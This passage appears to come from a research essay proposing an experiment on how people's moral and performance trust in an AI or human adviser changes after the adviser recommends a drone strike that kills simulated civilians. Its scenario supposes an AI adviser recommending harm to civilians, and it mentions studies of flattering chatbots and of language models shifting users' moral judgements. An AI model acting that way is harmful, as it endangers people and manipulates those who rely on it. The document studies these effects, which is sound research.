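Many experiments report trust as a single number. Scharowski and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the questionnaire from 2000 that researchers most often use for this. They had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and rate what they saw. The ratings fit two scales, one for trust and one for distrust, rather than the single scale the questionnaire's designers had proposed. The officer could score high on both, because she is confident about the locations the AI gives and wary of its recommendations. A single total would give her the same score as someone with no strong feelings about the AI.

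Separate scores for performance trust and moral trust capture more than a single trust score, but they usually rise and fall together. Malle and Ullman suggest that checking what each subscale predicts may be more useful than statistics that group correlated answers. An experiment can do this by giving participants one decision that should depend on moral trust, such as whether to approve a strike, and another that should depend only on performance trust.

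When participants choose whether to follow an AI, it is hard to tell whether following it raises their trust or trusting it leads them to follow it. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), participants had to decide whether to believe a healthcare robot or a person whose memory contradicted it. Those who followed the robot trusted it more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even a large difference would have been open to both explanations. The rationalisation view requires that following an AI raises trust in it, and only randomly assigning participants to follow the AI or not can test this.

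Scenario experiments assign people at random but usually ask them only to imagine the harm. Researchers writing for the Australian Army Research Centre contrast their simulations, in which they monitored what people actually chose, with earlier research that relied on surveys. Their findings suggest that people do not always consider an AI's data, although most researchers assume they do.

The mission experiments had people act, but no team had an unethical human in the AI's place. *Towards Ethical AI* measured trust in the human partner, who had done nothing wrong. In Schelble and colleagues' experiment, a person played the AI, so its conduct may have varied between sessions, which a recording would have prevented. Experiments that compared human and machine partners, such as Alarcon and colleagues', were often small.

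### An experiment with three random assignments

A better experiment could put participants in the officer's job in a simulation. Each participant would work alone with one adviser. Each launcher destroyed would earn the participant a small bonus, and each simulated civilian killed would take 50 cents from a real donation to charity. The session would have four steps:

1. The adviser gives the locations of 20 launchers, and 19 are right. Participants then rate their trust in the adviser.
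2. The adviser recommends a strike that it expects to kill twelve civilians, and the strike goes ahead.
3. Participants rate the adviser again.
4. The adviser makes two more recommendations, in random order. One is for another strike on an occupied building. The other has no moral content, such as which of two roads is clear of snow.

Chance would decide three things for each participant:

- Whether she carries out the first strike herself or watches a recording of another participant doing so. Watchers get the same bonus, so that both groups profit equally from the violation.
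- Whether, at the second strike, the estimate of civilian deaths appears beside the recommendation or on another screen that she has to open. Everyone has enough time to open it.
- Whether the researchers call the adviser an AI or a human analyst. The messages are identical.

This makes eight groups. A ninth would see the facts about the second strike without any recommendation, to show how many people choose to strike on their own judgement. Everyone would see the estimated death toll for the first strike, because participants who missed the violation could not forgive or excuse it.

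The researchers would measure moral trust, performance trust, checking and reliance. Malle and Ullman found that a ten-item form of their questionnaire works well for repeated ratings. Cheng and colleagues also used ten items, six for moral trust (such as "has integrity") and four for performance trust (such as "is capable"). Checking means opening the other screen before the strike, or looking at the drone's video of the roads. Reliance means accepting a recommendation when participants could have spent an extra minute working out the answer alone. Without that alternative, they might follow the adviser only because they had to.

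The experiment needs trust ratings from before the violation because labelling a teammate as AI or human can itself change trust. The University of Kent describes studies in which people were more averse to AI moral advisers than to human ones, although neither had done anything wrong.

Several parts of this design have precedents. Alarcon and colleagues made their prerecorded human partner believable by having participants meet the person, who then went to another room. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, cadets made moral decisions and two kinds of non-moral ones. The triage simulation in Kargarnovin and colleagues' review gives a reason to leave the final decision to the participant, because teams found the collaboration less believable and felt less moral pressure when the AI had full control.

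### What each reading predicts

| | Violations break trust | Automation bias | Rationalisation | Separate judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings by people who carried out the first strike | Both kinds of trust fall sharply | No prediction of its own | Trust falls only a little | Moral trust falls, performance trust holds |
| Ratings by people who watched it | Same as those who carried it out | Same as those who carried it out | Trust falls much further | Same as those who carried it out |
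| Second strike, deaths on another screen | Most people check and refuse | Many follow without checking | People who carried out the first strike follow more | Most people check and refuse |
| Second strike, deaths shown outright | Most people refuse | Most refuse (weak form) or many follow (strong form) | People who carried out the first strike follow more | Most people refuse |
| AI label compared with human label | Little difference | More people follow the AI (strong form) | Little difference | Little difference |
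| Road recommendation | Many people reject it | Most follow, often without checking | People who carried out the first strike follow more | Most follow |

The experiment includes the road recommendation because two of the explanations predict the same response to the strike. Someone who has lost all trust in the adviser and someone who has lost only moral trust should both refuse to kill more civilians. But only the person who has lost all trust should also doubt what the adviser says about the snow.

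### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, 60% of participants approve the second strike when the estimate of deaths is on another screen, and 25% approve it when the estimate is beside the recommendation. The groups differ only in how easily they could see the estimate, so failure to check it accounts for 35 percentage points of the first group's approval rate.

The record of who opened the screen can confirm this. If 60% of people approved the strike overall, and 45% opened the screen, of whom 25% approved, then about 89% of those who did not open it must have approved (0.45 × 25% + 0.55 × 89% ≈ 60%), which fits a failure to check. If nearly everyone opened the screen and 60% still approved, those who approved must have looked at the estimate without taking it in, as some of Manzey and colleagues' students did.

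Not all of the 25% who approve a strike with the deaths in plain view are showing strong automation bias. If 10% of the group without a recommendation also choose to strike, the advice accounts for only 15 percentage points. That could be the average of an 18-point effect when the adviser is called an AI and a 12-point effect when it is called a human. Of the 18 points, 6 would then come from the AI label and 12 from ordinary deference to an adviser.

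The ratings test the other readings. The table shows two possible results, on a scale from 0 to 7.

| | Before the first strike | After carrying it out | After watching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If people rationalise** | | | |
| Moral trust | 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Performance trust | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| **If people judge competence and ethics separately** | | | |
| Moral trust | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Performance trust | 5.8 | 5.6 | 5.6 |

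In the upper result, people who carried out the strike have 1.2 points more moral trust than people who watched it. They were assigned to these roles at random, so the difference cannot be due to people who already trusted the adviser choosing to follow it. Rationalisation is the most likely explanation for the difference, but it does not explain the 3.0 points of moral trust that the watchers kept.

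In the lower result, only performance trust remains, and to the same degree in both groups. If most participants also believe the adviser about the roads, separate judgement is enough to explain their trust. They respond much as the officer does in the two-belief calculation.

The experiment would need many more people than most earlier ones. About 30 in each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 25%, but showing that a label makes almost no difference takes many more. The researchers would need roughly 800 people, or 100 in each of the eight groups, to have the same chance of ruling out a difference of more than 10 percentage points between the AI and human labels. That many would also let them estimate the gap in moral trust between carrying out the strike and watching it to within about 0.2 points, if the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5.

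### Results that could still mislead

People may learn more about an adviser by acting on its advice than by watching someone else do so. Watchers would see the same screen, but they might pay less attention and forget how often the adviser had been right. To test for this, the researchers could add groups who carry out or watch a harmless recommendation. If carrying out a harmless one raises moral trust by 0.4 points compared with watching, rationalisation explains at most about 0.8 of the 1.2 points.

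Politeness could also raise the ratings. Everett and colleagues note that people apply social rules to machines, and participants who have met a human analyst may be even kinder. Participants should therefore answer the questionnaire anonymously on a separate computer, knowing that the adviser will never see their answers. Politeness is less likely to affect the decisions about strikes and roads, which cost money or take time.

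The "Does Not Fit" option could distort the comparison between AI and human advisers, because more people are likely to tick it for the AI and so drop out of its moral ratings. The researchers should report how many people ticked it in each group and rely more on what participants did.

Participants might keep trusting the adviser's performance because its ruthlessness makes it seem formidable, and they mistake this for skill. *Moral Behaviour Alters Impressions of Humans and AIs on Teams* reports four studies in which people read about teams of two humans and two AIs in chess, esports or poetry, and unethical AIs seemed more powerful. To test this explanation, the researchers could make the adviser less accurate about roads at the end of the session. People who trust it because of its record should then rely on it less.

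Testing several different violations would also show whether a result depends on the details of one strike. In Cheng and colleagues' research on flattering chatbots, for example, one of the imagined conflicts produced lower moral trust in the model than the others did.

The hardest problem is that several causes can operate in the same person. A participant may stop checking out of habit, defend a strike she carried out and still be right that the adviser is good at finding launchers. The causes may also affect one another. Suppose that, when the deaths are shown on another screen, the second strike is approved by 70% of the people who carried out the first and 50% of those who watched. When the deaths are in plain view, 25% of each group approve. The average gap is still 35 points, but it is 45 points for those who carried out the first strike and 25 for those who watched. Some people who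 carried out the first strike may have left the screen closed because they did not want to know what was on it. They would then have failed to check partly to protect themselves, and the experiment could detect this only because it varies both who carried out the first strike and where the deaths are shown.

So the experiment would estimate the size of several effects, not identify a single correct explanation. Researchers could not express those effects as shares of one total, because a difference of 35 percentage points in how often people follow the AI and a difference of 1.2 points in moral trust are on different scales.

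### Limits on making people complicit

Testing rationalisation requires some participants to do something they think is wrong. They must be able to refuse, and they should know beforehand that they may be asked to do something they object to and that they can stop without losing their pay. Telling them this probably would not spoil the test, since reminding people that they could refuse made little difference to their opinions in the large replication of induced compliance.

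Refusals complicate the analysis, because dropping everyone who refused would leave researchers comparing a selected group of willing participants with a full cross-section of watchers. They should instead analyse all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who refused. If 20% refused, and the request itself did not change those people's trust, a gap of 1.2 points between the groups would mean a gap of 1.5 among people willing to carry out the strike (1.2 ÷ 0.8).

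People under pressure may find it hard to use a right to refuse. *Robots in the moral loop* cites research by Grzyb and colleagues in which people obeyed robot authority figures about as much as human ones, so an ethics committee should not assume that people find it easy to refuse a machine. Cadets are a particular concern because they may take a military researcher's request as an order.

The researchers could avoid lying about the adviser by having a real AI write the recommendations and a real analyst read and sign them, so that both labels would be accurate. Participants who have talked themselves into accepting civilian deaths should not be left with that view. The researchers should therefore tell participants afterwards that they chose the harmful recommendation on purpose, and contact them again some weeks later, since Lyu and colleagues found that conversations with a language model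 still affected people's moral judgements after two weeks.

The harm also has to be small, because researchers should not have participants do serious harm. At 50 cents for each simulated death, the first strike costs the charity $6. Someone who has done that has far less to justify than an officer who has killed twelve people, so the experiment would probably underestimate how much the officer rationalises.
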